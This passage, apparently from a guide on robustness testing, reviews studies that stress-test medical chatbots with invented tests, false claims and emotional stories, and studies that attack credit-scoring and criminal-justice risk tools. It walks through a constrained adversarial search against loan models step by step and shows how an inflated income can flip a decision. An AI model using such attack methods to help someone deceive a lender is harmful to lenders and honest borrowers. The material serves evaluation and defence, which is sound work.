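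### Invented tests and false claims

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, planted one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease in each of 300 made-up medical cases that doctors had checked. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). A model's answer counted as an error if it treated the invention as real and elaborated on it. One answer described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

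Six models, including GPT-4o, had error rates of 50% to 82% when given prompts containing a false detail. When the researchers added a short warning to the prompt, the average fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Lead author Mahmud Omar said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the models could be misled whether the false detail was deliberate or accidental. Chang and colleagues, however, classed the test as intentional misrepresentation.

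In the retest by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 elaborated on 65% of the invented details by default and 7.67% after the warning. It did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better than GPT-4o with it. A developer's instructions can therefore matter more than the choice of model. A hospital has to test its chatbot with the exact instructions it will have when patients use it, because the same model may perform very differently with other instructions.

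Testers should check how the warning affects answers about real terms, because a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would make no errors on invented ones but would also dismiss genuine rare diseases. They could mix 300 invented terms with 300 real but uncommon ones and report the errors on each set. They should also record what the model tells the patient to do. If a chatbot invents an explanation for "serum neurostatin", the mistake is much less dangerous when it still sends someone with crushing chest pain to hospital than when it recommends staying at home because the result is normal.

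Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, apply this idea to orthodontics. Of their 100 questions, 45 name something that doesn't exist. They sort five models' errors by what a clinician who acted on them would do, and they count an invented treatment protocol as more serious than an invented citation.

The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study described by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, using material from hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that models more readily accepted false claims written in authoritative clinical language. A mistake copied into a discharge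 note may therefore do more harm than the same mistake in a patient's own words, so testers should try both.

### False claims compared with everyday wording

Patients get facts wrong and also use ordinary words for medical terms, and a test can measure which harms a model's answers more. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, July 2026) compared the two by giving 100 questions from each of three datasets to four small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano. All four were already old by then and much weaker than the leading models.

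Zhao and Yang made two altered versions of each question. One began with a false health claim and a note that the evidence didn't support it. The other replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary. The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, and everyday wording lowered it by 1.4. The table gives the average for the four models on each dataset.

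| Dataset | False claim added | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about biomedical research | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Medical licensing exam questions | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Tweets for or against COVID-19 vaccines | −12.3 | −0.5 |

The tweets account for more than half of the damage from false claims, but they are the least like medical advice. The task was to say whether a tweet favoured vaccines. In one example, Zhao and Yang put a claim that natural immunity is better than vaccination before a favourable tweet, and all four models changed their answer. The claim itself takes a side on vaccines, so the models may have classified it instead of the tweet. On the exam questions, which are closest to a consultation, the two kinds of change had more similar effects.

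Flip rates under false claims ranged from 9% to 38%, according to the paper's summary, although its detailed results include a rate of 5% for Llama on one task. Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-nano lost 8, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right. The models ran with randomness switched off, so most of these flips should come from the false claims.

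With so few questions, the smaller differences are unreliable. In Zhao and Yang's own figures, the accuracy ranges with and without false claims overlap for every model except Mistral, which lost 12.4 points, although they write that the ranges don't overlap. Comparing results on the same questions before and after the change is more sensitive than comparing ranges, and would probably confirm the drops for Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano too. But it wouldn't show that Llama's loss of 2.4 points, or the average loss of 1.4 points from everyday wording, was more than chance.

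Everyday wording can still cause a model to get a particular question wrong. In a question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the replacements changed the names of the diagnostic tests, so the question no longer matched the answer options. Two of the four models went from a right answer to a wrong one, though these errors may be due as much to the rewriting as to the models.

### Why an emotional story made so little difference

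In contrast to this evidence of sensitivity, *The Paradox of Robustness* (January 2026) found that emotional stories barely affected decisions in medicine, finance and education. It used nine scenarios, three from each field, with explicit rules. In one medical scenario, a patient goes to the front of the queue if their blood oxygen is below 92%. The researchers added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of about the same length, so that a longer prompt couldn't explain any difference.

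The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B. The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs of decisions differed. The decision with the story was more favourable in about half of those pairs and less favourable in the rest, as random variation would produce.

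When the researchers changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, the models responded correctly in 82.2% of cases, and in at least 97% of the medical and financial ones, so they weren't simply ignoring the prompt. Their failures were mostly in two education scenarios where they had to judge whether a student's documents were good enough.

Both this study and *The Medium is the Message* tested Llama-3-8B, so newer models can't be the main reason for the different results. When Llama-3-8B had rules to follow, its decisions were equally favourable with and without the story. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A model told to prioritise anyone below 92% needs only to compare two numbers, and a sad story doesn't change them. The models in *The Medium is the Message* had no rule for when a tired cancer patient can stay at home, so they had to weigh the whole message, and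 a small change in emphasis could change a close decision. The medical students in MedPerturb often disagreed on such questions, which suggests that they found them hard too.

The changes to the inputs also differed. The emotional stories were separate from the facts and written to contain no evidence. A hedge or an intensifier alters the sentence that describes the symptom, and a false claim adds a new "fact". Even a strict rule gives little protection against false claims. If a patient reports an oxygen level of 89% when it is really 96%, a model that follows the rule perfectly will move them up the queue.

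*The Paradox of Robustness* limits its conclusion to decisions with explicit rules. That limit is needed because, in its tests, seven of the eight models abandoned the rules when the prompt directly told them to. Xiong and colleagues also found that strong emotion can affect a model when its task is to write a supportive reply, where it should respond to the emotion rather than ignore it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's empathy score fell from 4.9 to 1.3 out of 5 on highly emotional messages.

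Researchers could test this explanation directly by taking a few hundred patient messages, writing an explicit triage rule for each, and giving the models every message with and without its rule, once with changes in style and once with an emotional story. If rules protect the models, style should matter much less when a rule is present, and emotional stories should matter more when it is absent. The result would help developers decide whether to give a chatbot rules or rely on its judgement.

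### Recent models and the form of the question

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it that month on 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included an anchoring statement (a remark that might pull the chatbot's judgement in one direction). The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

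It recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. This error rate doesn't show how often the advice differed between the 16 versions of a case.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios and concluded that the exam format had caused the triage failures. The exam's prompts forced the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, told it not to use its own knowledge and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people normally use chatbots. Some of the models tested were released in early 2026, so the study is more up to date than most of the work on wording and tone.

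The objection is reasonable and also applies to MedPerturb's yes-or-no questions. A good triage nurse would ask a patient with vague symptoms several questions before deciding. But none of the five models was the one behind ChatGPT Health, which the original study's log lists as a small GPT-5 model. The reply can therefore show that format affects other models, but not that it caused ChatGPT Health's errors. Seventeen scenarios is also a very small sample, since each one accounts for about 6 percentage points.

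A tester can also vary the format of the input by giving the same chatbot the same cases both as exam questions and as messages that patients might write. When the cases are written as patient messages, the chatbot should be free to ask questions, and someone has to answer them. A simulated patient can do this cheaply, but it will answer every question clearly and truthfully unless the tester instructs it otherwise. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or stop replying, so at least some of the test conversations should include these behaviors.

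## Testing credit models

A loan application combines facts the borrower enters, facts the lender looks up, and figures that software calculates from both. If a tester changes all of them freely, many of the resulting applicants could never exist, and the test will show little about what a dishonest borrower could achieve.

### Which fields a borrower can change

The table covers six fields that credit models often use. Their sources vary by lender, so a tester should check where each field comes from in the system under test.

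| Field | Source | How a borrower could change it | How the lender could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Borrower | Type a higher figure or forge a payslip | Bank statements, tax records or a call to the employer |
| Purpose of the loan | Borrower | Pick another option | Hard to check before paying out |
| Card balance | Credit bureau | Pay off some of the debt | Compare with a second bureau |
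| Missed payments | Credit bureau | Dispute the entry | Ask the earlier lender |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Lender's software | Change the income or the debt | Recalculate it |
| Monthly instalment | Lender's software | Ask for a different amount or term | Recalculate it |

An applicant who earns 5,000 a month and pays 1,500 of it towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. If the applicant claims to earn 6,000, the ratio must fall to 0.25. A test that raises the income but leaves the ratio at 0.30 implies debt payments of 1,800 a month, although the applicant changed only the income.

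This mistake can change the result. Suppose the model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 9%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. The extra 1,000 of income multiplies the odds of default by 0.90, and the lower ratio multiplies them by a further 0.82. Changing only the income reduces the estimate to 8.2%, so the tester records a refusal. Changing both reduces it to 6.8%, so the lie would get the applicant accepted.

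Some links between fields are more complicated. For a loan of $A$ over $n$ months at a monthly interest rate $r$, the instalment is

$$A\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}.$$

A loan of 12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 399. To test a request for 10,000 instead, the tester also has to change the instalment to 332.

A tester can still submit a few impossible applicants to see whether the lender's software detects the contradiction, but should report those results separately from the flip rate.

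### Attacks that follow the rules

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested a system at a major bank. Standard attack methods produced many altered records that changed the decision, but every one broke a rule that real records obey. The researchers then wrote a search for altered records that would change the decision, follow the rules and obtain a larger overdraft. It found thousands of valid attacks. Retraining the model on those examples made the same attack fail, though a different attack might still have worked.

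In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) set out ten scenarios that vary what an attacker knows about the model, its training data and the rules that link fields in an application. They assume that a monitoring system quarantines any application that breaks a rule and returns a refusal. An applicant who knows only the form may therefore be less able to fool the model than an insider.

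Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe a faster search. It handles four kinds of rule: which fields the attacker can't change, the lowest and highest value of each field, whether a field holds a number or a category, and how fields relate to each other. The search turns each relationship into a penalty. For example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts, so the penalty is $\max(0,\ \text{open}-\text{total})$, which is zero for any valid record. The attack looks for a record $x$ that maximises

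$$\ell(h(x),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's output, $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is.

The search works as follows:

1. Start from a real application, and also from a random point near it.
2. Use the model's internal calculations to find which small changes would increase the expression above most quickly, and make them.
3. If the record is now too far from the original, pull it back within the distance limit.
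4. Recalculate every field that follows from others.
5. Repeat, halving the size of the changes when progress stalls.
6. If no valid attack appears after ten rounds, switch to a slower method that breeds new records from the most promising ones for 100 generations.

Step 4 is the repair that the debt-to-income example needs. When Simonetto and colleagues left it out of the fast part of the search, the attack became much weaker on the credit data but barely changed on the other three datasets. The same credit model caught 6.3% of bad loans under the attack with step 4 and 30.4% without it, which made the model look almost five times as robust.

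The credit data cover 1.2 million loans made through Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. Borrowers failed to repay a fifth of the loans. The researchers treated the 19 fields that Lending Club controlled as fixed and wrote ten rules linking the others. They attacked only bad loans that the model had correctly flagged, so the percentages below are shares of bad loans caught, not overall accuracy. LowProFool is an older attack that ignores the links between fields. *Adversarial training* means training a model on both attacked and ordinary records.

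| Neural network | No attack | LowProFool | Constrained Adaptive Attack | After adversarial training, no attack | After adversarial training, Constrained Adaptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

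A lender that tested only with LowProFool would think all five models were almost perfectly robust. The records LowProFool altered either didn't change the decision or broke a rule, and the scoring counts both as a success for the model. TabularBench, the later benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, includes more than 200 models across five subjects. For models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules didn't predict resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so a lender can't run the easier test that ignores the rules and adjust the result.

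Adversarial training worked well for two of the credit models and ruined two others. After training, TabNet predicted that every borrower would repay, so it caught no bad loans, yet its overall accuracy was 79.9%. TabTransformer is more useful after the same training, but it flags about 51% of all loans as bad, up from 45%. Some of its protection therefore comes from flagging more borrowers who would have repaid.

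Another experiment shows that these results are only upper limits on robustness. When the researchers raised the distance limit from 1 to 5, the share of bad loans that STG caught under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The higher limit permits every change that the lower one did, so the model can't have become more robust. The search for attacks must have worked less well in the larger space.

The distance limit doesn't account for how difficult or expensive each lie would be. The benchmark also attacked only neural networks, although decision-tree software ranked the loans just as well. A lender that uses decision trees could still run the attack's slower evolutionary search, which doesn't need the model's internal calculations.

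### Changing six fields on Lending Club loans

The September 2026 study *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* restricted its attacks to fields that a borrower might influence: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. The researchers took 396,030 Lending Club loans and trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a newer type of neural network. They then tried four attacks:

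- *Fast Gradient Sign Method* (FGSM) calculates which way each field should move to make a defaulter look safe, then moves it once by a fixed amount.
- *Projected Gradient Descent* (PGD) does this in 40 smaller steps within the same limit.
- *DeepFool* looks for the smallest change that will cross the decision threshold.
- *Salt-and-pepper noise* sets some numbers to their lowest or highest value and swaps some categories, without trying to help the borrower.

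They also trained each model on a mixture of all four attacks, which made up 20% of the training data. The table shows the share of eventual defaulters that each model flagged, averaged over repeated splits of the data. Results for PGD were almost identical to those for FGSM.

| Model and training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 75.6% | 65.2% | 56.1% | 73.7% |
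| Logistic regression, mixed | 75.0% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 76.5% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 74.3% |
| Neural network, mixed | 74.0% | 85.5% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 75.8% | 65.9% | 60.2% | 73.9% |
| Transformer, mixed | 74.8% | 93.9% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

DeepFool caused the logistic regression to approve about 2,400 more defaulters in a test set of roughly 62,600 loans. The drop in AUROC, from 0.905 to 0.872, might not worry a lender on its own.

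Mixed training removed most of the damage from DeepFool and reduced performance only slightly when there was no attack. It didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise, where all three models caught slightly fewer defaulters than before. Training on a single attack gave even narrower protection. Models trained on FGSM or PGD resisted both of those attacks but did no better than ordinary models against random noise.

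The results for FGSM look too good, because after mixed training the transformer caught a larger share of the defaulters who lied (93.9%) than of those who told the truth (74.8%). The researchers explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift.

The detailed results suggest a further reason. Each model approved exactly the same share of good borrowers with and without these attacks, so the attacks must have altered only the defaulters' records. Any trace of manipulation was therefore a perfect sign of default. Suppose instead that, among 1,000 real applicants, all 200 who will default inflate their income, and so do 400 of the 800 who will repay. Only a third of the applicants who inflate their income will default. A fairer test would alter some good borrowers' applications too.

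The scores on clean data are also suspect. All three models had AUROCs of about 0.90, whereas the models in TabularBench reached only 0.71 to 0.72 on Lending Club loans. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of these data include inputs that reveal the outcome. Postcode is the field to check first. Random noise, which could swap postcodes, did far more damage here than on the study's second dataset, where the equivalent field was the borrower's state.

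The second dataset came from Prosper, another American lending platform, and was much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each test set. The clean AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.71. The same attacks did more harm there. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Random noise lowered it only to 0.690. Mixed training raised the two attacked scores to about 0.76. The general pattern held on both platforms, but a lender can't assume that the effect on its own model would be the same size as on either.

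The test also allowed attacks to lower card balances, but lenders usually get these from a credit bureau, so a borrower can't simply type a lower one. The researchers describe no rule that ties the debt-to-income ratio to income, so an attack could raise income from 5,000 to 6,000 while cutting the ratio from 0.30 to 0.20, which would mean that monthly debt had fallen by 300. The test was stricter about the interest rate and Lending Club's risk grade, which it kept fixed even though a false income might have improved both.

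The size of the changes is also odd, because FGSM could move each number by a tenth of its full range, whatever its starting value. If incomes in the data ran from 0 to 250,000 a year, an applicant who earns 20,000 could add 25,000, and so could one who earns 200,000. A loan officer would surely question the lower earner's claim more.

The researchers acknowledge most of this, calling the attacks stylised approximations that don't fully capture what is feasible, what borrowers stand to gain or how lenders verify applications. The study is useful for comparing training methods, but not for estimating how much fraud a lender would suffer. To estimate that, a tester should search through the false answers that would get past the lender's checks, and update the fields that depend on each answer.

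### Lying about behaviour and changing it

A borrower can misreport a fact or change the fact itself. Someone with a card balance of 3,000 and a limit of 10,000 uses 30% of the limit. Paying off 2,000 cuts that to 10%, and the new record is accurate. The risk may well have fallen if the money came from spending less, but it is unchanged if the money came from a relative who wants it back next week.

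People both misreport information and change their behavior to influence how they are assessed. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% on a later survey, apparently to look poorer. It also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Those savings were real, but the motive may have made them a less reliable predictor of repayment.

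Checking documents catches many lies but doesn't catch real behaviour aimed at the score. A lender has to consider how people will respond once they know what the model rewards. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues treat this as a game in which the lender chooses a rule, and applicants then change their records if the benefit exceeds the cost. An applicant with true record $x$ presents the record $x'$ that maximises

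$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the value of the decision that $x'$ brings and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of getting from one record to the other.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with savings of at least 1,000, because such people usually repay. A loan is worth 200 to an applicant, and each extra 100 of savings costs 50 to arrange, so anyone with between 600 and 1,000 will top up their account to qualify. A lender who expects this can raise the requirement to 1,400, so that only people who already have more than 1,000 will find it worthwhile to qualify. The loans then go to the people the lender intended, but someone with 1,100 has to spend 150 to get a loan they would have received for nothing if applicants didn't top up their savings to qualify.

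This calculation works because everyone faces the same cost. If costs differ, some people with little money but generous relatives will qualify, and some good borrowers won't. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

To use this theory, a lender needs to know what each change costs people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured those costs with a phone app designed to resemble those of Kenyan lenders who turn data on people's phone use into credit scores. The study had 1,557 participants, according to the 2020 version of the paper. Its registration, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2019), specifies adults who owned a smartphone and could travel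 to a research centre in Nairobi.

The researchers first randomly assigned people rewards for particular behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving more texts in a week, and measured how much their behaviour changed. People found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and texts changed more than calls. The average length of a call was easier to manipulate than the variation in length. Average weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80.

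The model behind the method assumes that each further change costs more than the last. If a score rewards a behaviour with weight $\beta$ and a person's cost of changing it is $c$, that person moves from their natural level $x$ to

$$x^*=x+\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

With a weight of 6 and a cost of 2, someone makes three extra calls a week. With a cost of 12, they make half an extra call on average. An ordinary model chooses its weights to predict the outcome $y$ from $x$. The manipulation-robust version chooses them to predict $y$ from $x^*$, by minimising the average of

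$$\left(y-\alpha-\beta\left(x+\frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If $c$ were the same for everyone, all participants would add the same number of calls and the model could just subtract them. The damage comes from differences between people, and Björkegren and colleagues found large ones. Participants who considered themselves good with technology changed their behaviour more easily.

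In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, then roughly $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high-earning or intelligent. Only some learned how the app classified people. On average, the robust models were more accurate than LASSO, a standard method for fitting linear models. Revealing the rule reduced the standard models' performance by 23% and the robust models' by 9.3%, a loss 59% smaller, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 96%.

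This is unusually good evidence because people manipulated the inputs for real money, which no search algorithm can imitate. But the app predicted traits such as income and intelligence, not default, and people who fooled it kept the reward without taking on a debt. The models were also linear, while many lenders use more complicated ones. The experiment shows that anticipating manipulation can work, but it didn't measure the effect on a lender's losses.

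A lender could copy the first stage cheaply by offering a few hundred volunteers small payments to change the behaviours that raise scores in its model, and comparing them with volunteers who get no such offer. Inputs that change a lot for a small payment should probably get less weight, even if they predicted repayment well when nobody was trying to change them.

### Errors in credit files

A truthful borrower can still be refused a loan because of someone else's mistake in their credit file. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission's researchers helped 1,001 consumers check their files at the three national credit bureaus and dispute apparent errors. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender. After the bureaus had dealt with the disputes, 13% of all the participants had a different credit score and 5.2% had moved into a better risk category,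 which could mean a cheaper car loan.

The 5.2% is roughly a flip rate measured on real errors, but it counts people for whom any of the three files led to a better category, so a lender that uses one bureau would probably see fewer changes. It also misses most errors that help the borrower, since hardly anyone disputes a missing debt. The figure is old, and the bureaus' accuracy may have changed since then.

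Credit files from before and after a correction make good test cases. The person is the same and the corrected file is probably more accurate, so the lender can run both versions through its model and count how often the decision changes. Without such pairs, a tester can add common mistakes to clean files, such as a debt listed twice, a repaid loan still marked as unpaid, or an account that belongs to someone with a similar name. The tester must also update any totals the mistake affects. For example, a duplicated car loan with payments of 300 a month raises the applicant's monthly debt payments from 1,500 to 1,800 and the debt-to-income ratio from 0.30 to 0.36.

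As with hospital records, random noise is a poor substitute for realistic errors, because a real error changes a bankruptcy count from 0 to 1, not 0.05.

### When the economy changes

A recession can cause a large distribution shift. According to the Federal Reserve, US banks wrote off about 4% of their credit card lending in 2007 and more than 10%, at an annual rate, in early 2010. The mix of borrowers also changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much riskier any one person became. But a model built on pre-crisis loans could not have predicted the rise from application forms alone.

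Suppose a recession doubles every applicant's odds of default. Someone with an estimated risk of 5% now has a true risk of 9.5%. The AUROC doesn't change, but the decision threshold is now wrong. To keep the same standard, a lender that refuses anyone above 8% would have to refuse anyone the model scores above 4.2%.

Lenders can test whether a credit model withstands changing conditions by training it on earlier years and using it on later ones, including at least one recession year. They should check the AUROC and also compare predicted with actual defaults in each risk band. If a lender's records don't go back to a recession, it can at least multiply the predicted odds of default by 1.5, 2 and 3 and work out how much money it would lose before it noticed the change.

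### Language models as underwriters

Language models can read a whole loan application, including letters and payslips, and recommend a decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. At a score of 640, the main model recommended approving about 95% of White applicants but fewer than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Telling the model to avoid bias removed most of the gap. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

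*The Paradox of Robustness* tested newer models on finance cases and found that emotional stories hardly affected their decisions, but those cases used explicit rules. Neither study covers an applicant who lies about money. A lender could test that by giving the model an application with an income of 6,000, monthly debts of 1,500 and a stated debt-to-income ratio of 0.30, and checking whether it flags the mismatch. The lender could then correct the ratio to 0.25 but attach a payslip for 5,000. A model that approves the loan without mentioning the payslip shouldn't be used unless a person also checks the applications.

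## Testing risk assessment tools in criminal justice

Defendants supply very little of the information that a risk assessment tool uses, whereas borrowers fill in part of their own loan applications. Eight of the Public Safety Assessment's nine inputs describe charges, convictions, sentences or missed court dates, and the ninth is age. Police, prosecutors and court staff create the records of those events, usually without asking the defendant.

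Some tools also use interviews. COMPAS, a commercial American tool, asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that ideas about race can influence how people interpret that question. Dutch probation officers assess sex offenders with a tool called STABLE-2007, which has them score traits such as loneliness and hostility from 0 to 2, and two officers could easily score the same man differently.

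A defendant can lie in an interview, but most manipulation and most errors have to come through officials.

### Recomputing scores without the unproven charges

When police in San Francisco take someone to jail, the officer tells the jail which charges to enter. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, report virtually no oversight of that choice. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three. Staff run the Public Safety Assessment within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home sooner. The tool uses the officer's charges because the district attorney does not review them until about 48 hours after booking.

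In the version they studied, the current charge didn't affect the two six-point scores, for missing court and for a new arrest. It affected the recommendation through three other rules:

- A charge on a list of very serious offences, such as murder or robbery, led straight to "release not recommended", the highest of four levels. So did a violent charge combined with the tool's flag for new violence.
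- A charge on a second list, such as arson, raised the recommendation by one level. So did the flag without a violent charge.
- A violent charge also counted towards the flag itself.

Someone who scores 2 for the risk of missing court and 3 for the risk of a new arrest would normally get the lowest level, release with court reminders. If the officer books that person for robbery, the recommendation jumps to the highest level. If the prosecutor later reduces the charge to theft, the reason for the jump no longer applies, but the judge may already have made the first decision.

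Lum and colleagues measured how often this kind of thing happened. The city's Public Defender's Office had saved 2,450 assessments as scanned images during a pilot from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The researchers typed in the contents, removed incomplete and duplicate forms, and matched the rest to court records, which left 1,916. (The exclusions they list would leave 1,936, but the difference is too small to matter.)

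They then wrote code to reproduce the tool and checked its results against the original forms. The final recommendation matched in 97.4% of cases. Nearly all the mismatches involved one combination of scores that required staff to make a further judgement, and staff seem to have understood the instructions differently. For the other combinations, the recommendation matched in 99.5% of cases.

Finally, they ran the code twice on the roughly 1,690 cases (88.3%) in which every charge had been settled. The first run used the booking charges, and the second used only charges from that arrest that ended in a conviction.

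| Result | Booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Charge leads straight to the highest level | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charge or flag raises the recommendation one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Flag for new violence | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation, from 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Using the booking charges made the recommendation more restrictive in 27.4% of cases, or roughly 460. This flip rate counts changes in only one direction, after a change to one input. The comparison was between two runs of the code, rather than between the second run and the original forms, so differences in how staff read the instructions did not affect the result.

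Unproven charges raised the final recommendation at almost the same rate for Black defendants (27.2%) and others (27.5%), but they led straight to the highest level for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others. The final recommendation didn't show this gap because more Black defendants were already at or near the highest level before the charge counted, so the charge often couldn't raise their level further. If a county changed its rules to release more people, it could expose a racial gap that the old rules had hidden. A tester should report the flags and automatic increases as well as the final recommendation, especially since judges in San Francisco saw them all on the same sheet.

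### Whether conviction is the right comparison

The 27.4% figure would be too high if many of the dropped charges were true. A true charge may be dropped because a witness refuses to testify, or because a prosecutor accepts a guilty plea to theft from someone who committed robbery. The study also counted some defendants as having no conviction for this arrest even though they had pleaded guilty in a different case as part of a joint deal. Excluding these defendants lowered the figures, though Lum and colleagues say the overall pattern stayed the same.

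The figure could also be too low. Prosecutors often file the same charges that the officer chose, and plea bargaining starts from those charges. Several studies have found that people held in jail before trial plead guilty to charges they would otherwise have escaped. If an inflated charge leads the tool to recommend detention and the judge agrees, the detention may help produce a conviction that makes the charge look justified.

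A more practical objection is that nobody knows yet whether the defendant will be convicted when the judge has to decide. The study shows how much the recommendation depends on charges that don't hold up, but it doesn't show that staff could have done better with the information they had that day. A tester could instead run the tool on the charges that the district attorney files about two days later, which were also in the court data. This would show how many recommendations would change if the court repeated the assessment after the prosecutor's review. The number would probably be smaller than 27%, but a court could act on it.

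Neither comparison separates manipulation from honest disagreement. Lum and colleagues suggest tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges. If they do this more often after a court adopts the tool, and mainly for charges on the tool's lists, some officers may be trying to influence the result. A police department could also run an experiment in which it gives officers the same ten written incidents, shows the lists to half of the officers, and runs the charges they choose through the tool. Comparing the difference between the two groups with the ordinary variation within each would show how knowing the lists changes what officers do.

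All the cases came from one city's public defender. Boudin worked in that office at the time and had just won election as district attorney when the paper appeared, according to HRDAG's *Overbooking's Impact on Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020). The code check makes it unlikely that this affected the arithmetic, but a defence lawyer would naturally choose conviction as the standard. The tool's publisher has since made the increases based on charges optional guidance, so the 27% may not apply to courts that use the newer version. The study has no data on what judges decided.

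### Swapped formulas in the Netherlands

A tool can also give the wrong answer even when every input is right. Dutch probation officers began using OxRec in 2018 to help them advise prosecutors and judges. It estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years from 13 facts, including age, sex, income and drug misuse. In 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year.

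The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the program code in 2025. Its report, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes three faults that had been there from the start:

- The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. Prisoners' estimates came out too low, and everyone else's too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they then got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two faults cancelled out.
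- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the estimate of general reoffending. The published weight is 0.571, so the estimates for people who misused drugs were too low.

The probation service had also left out two factors that the original model used. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, because that share of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had such a background. The service had no data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as having none. Because of these faults and omissions, OxRec had never produced the estimate its developers intended.

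To measure the effect, the Inspectorate generated all possible combinations of answers, about 2.9 million. It calculated an estimate for each combination with both the correct formula and the probation service's version, then compared the resulting risk categories (low, medium or high).

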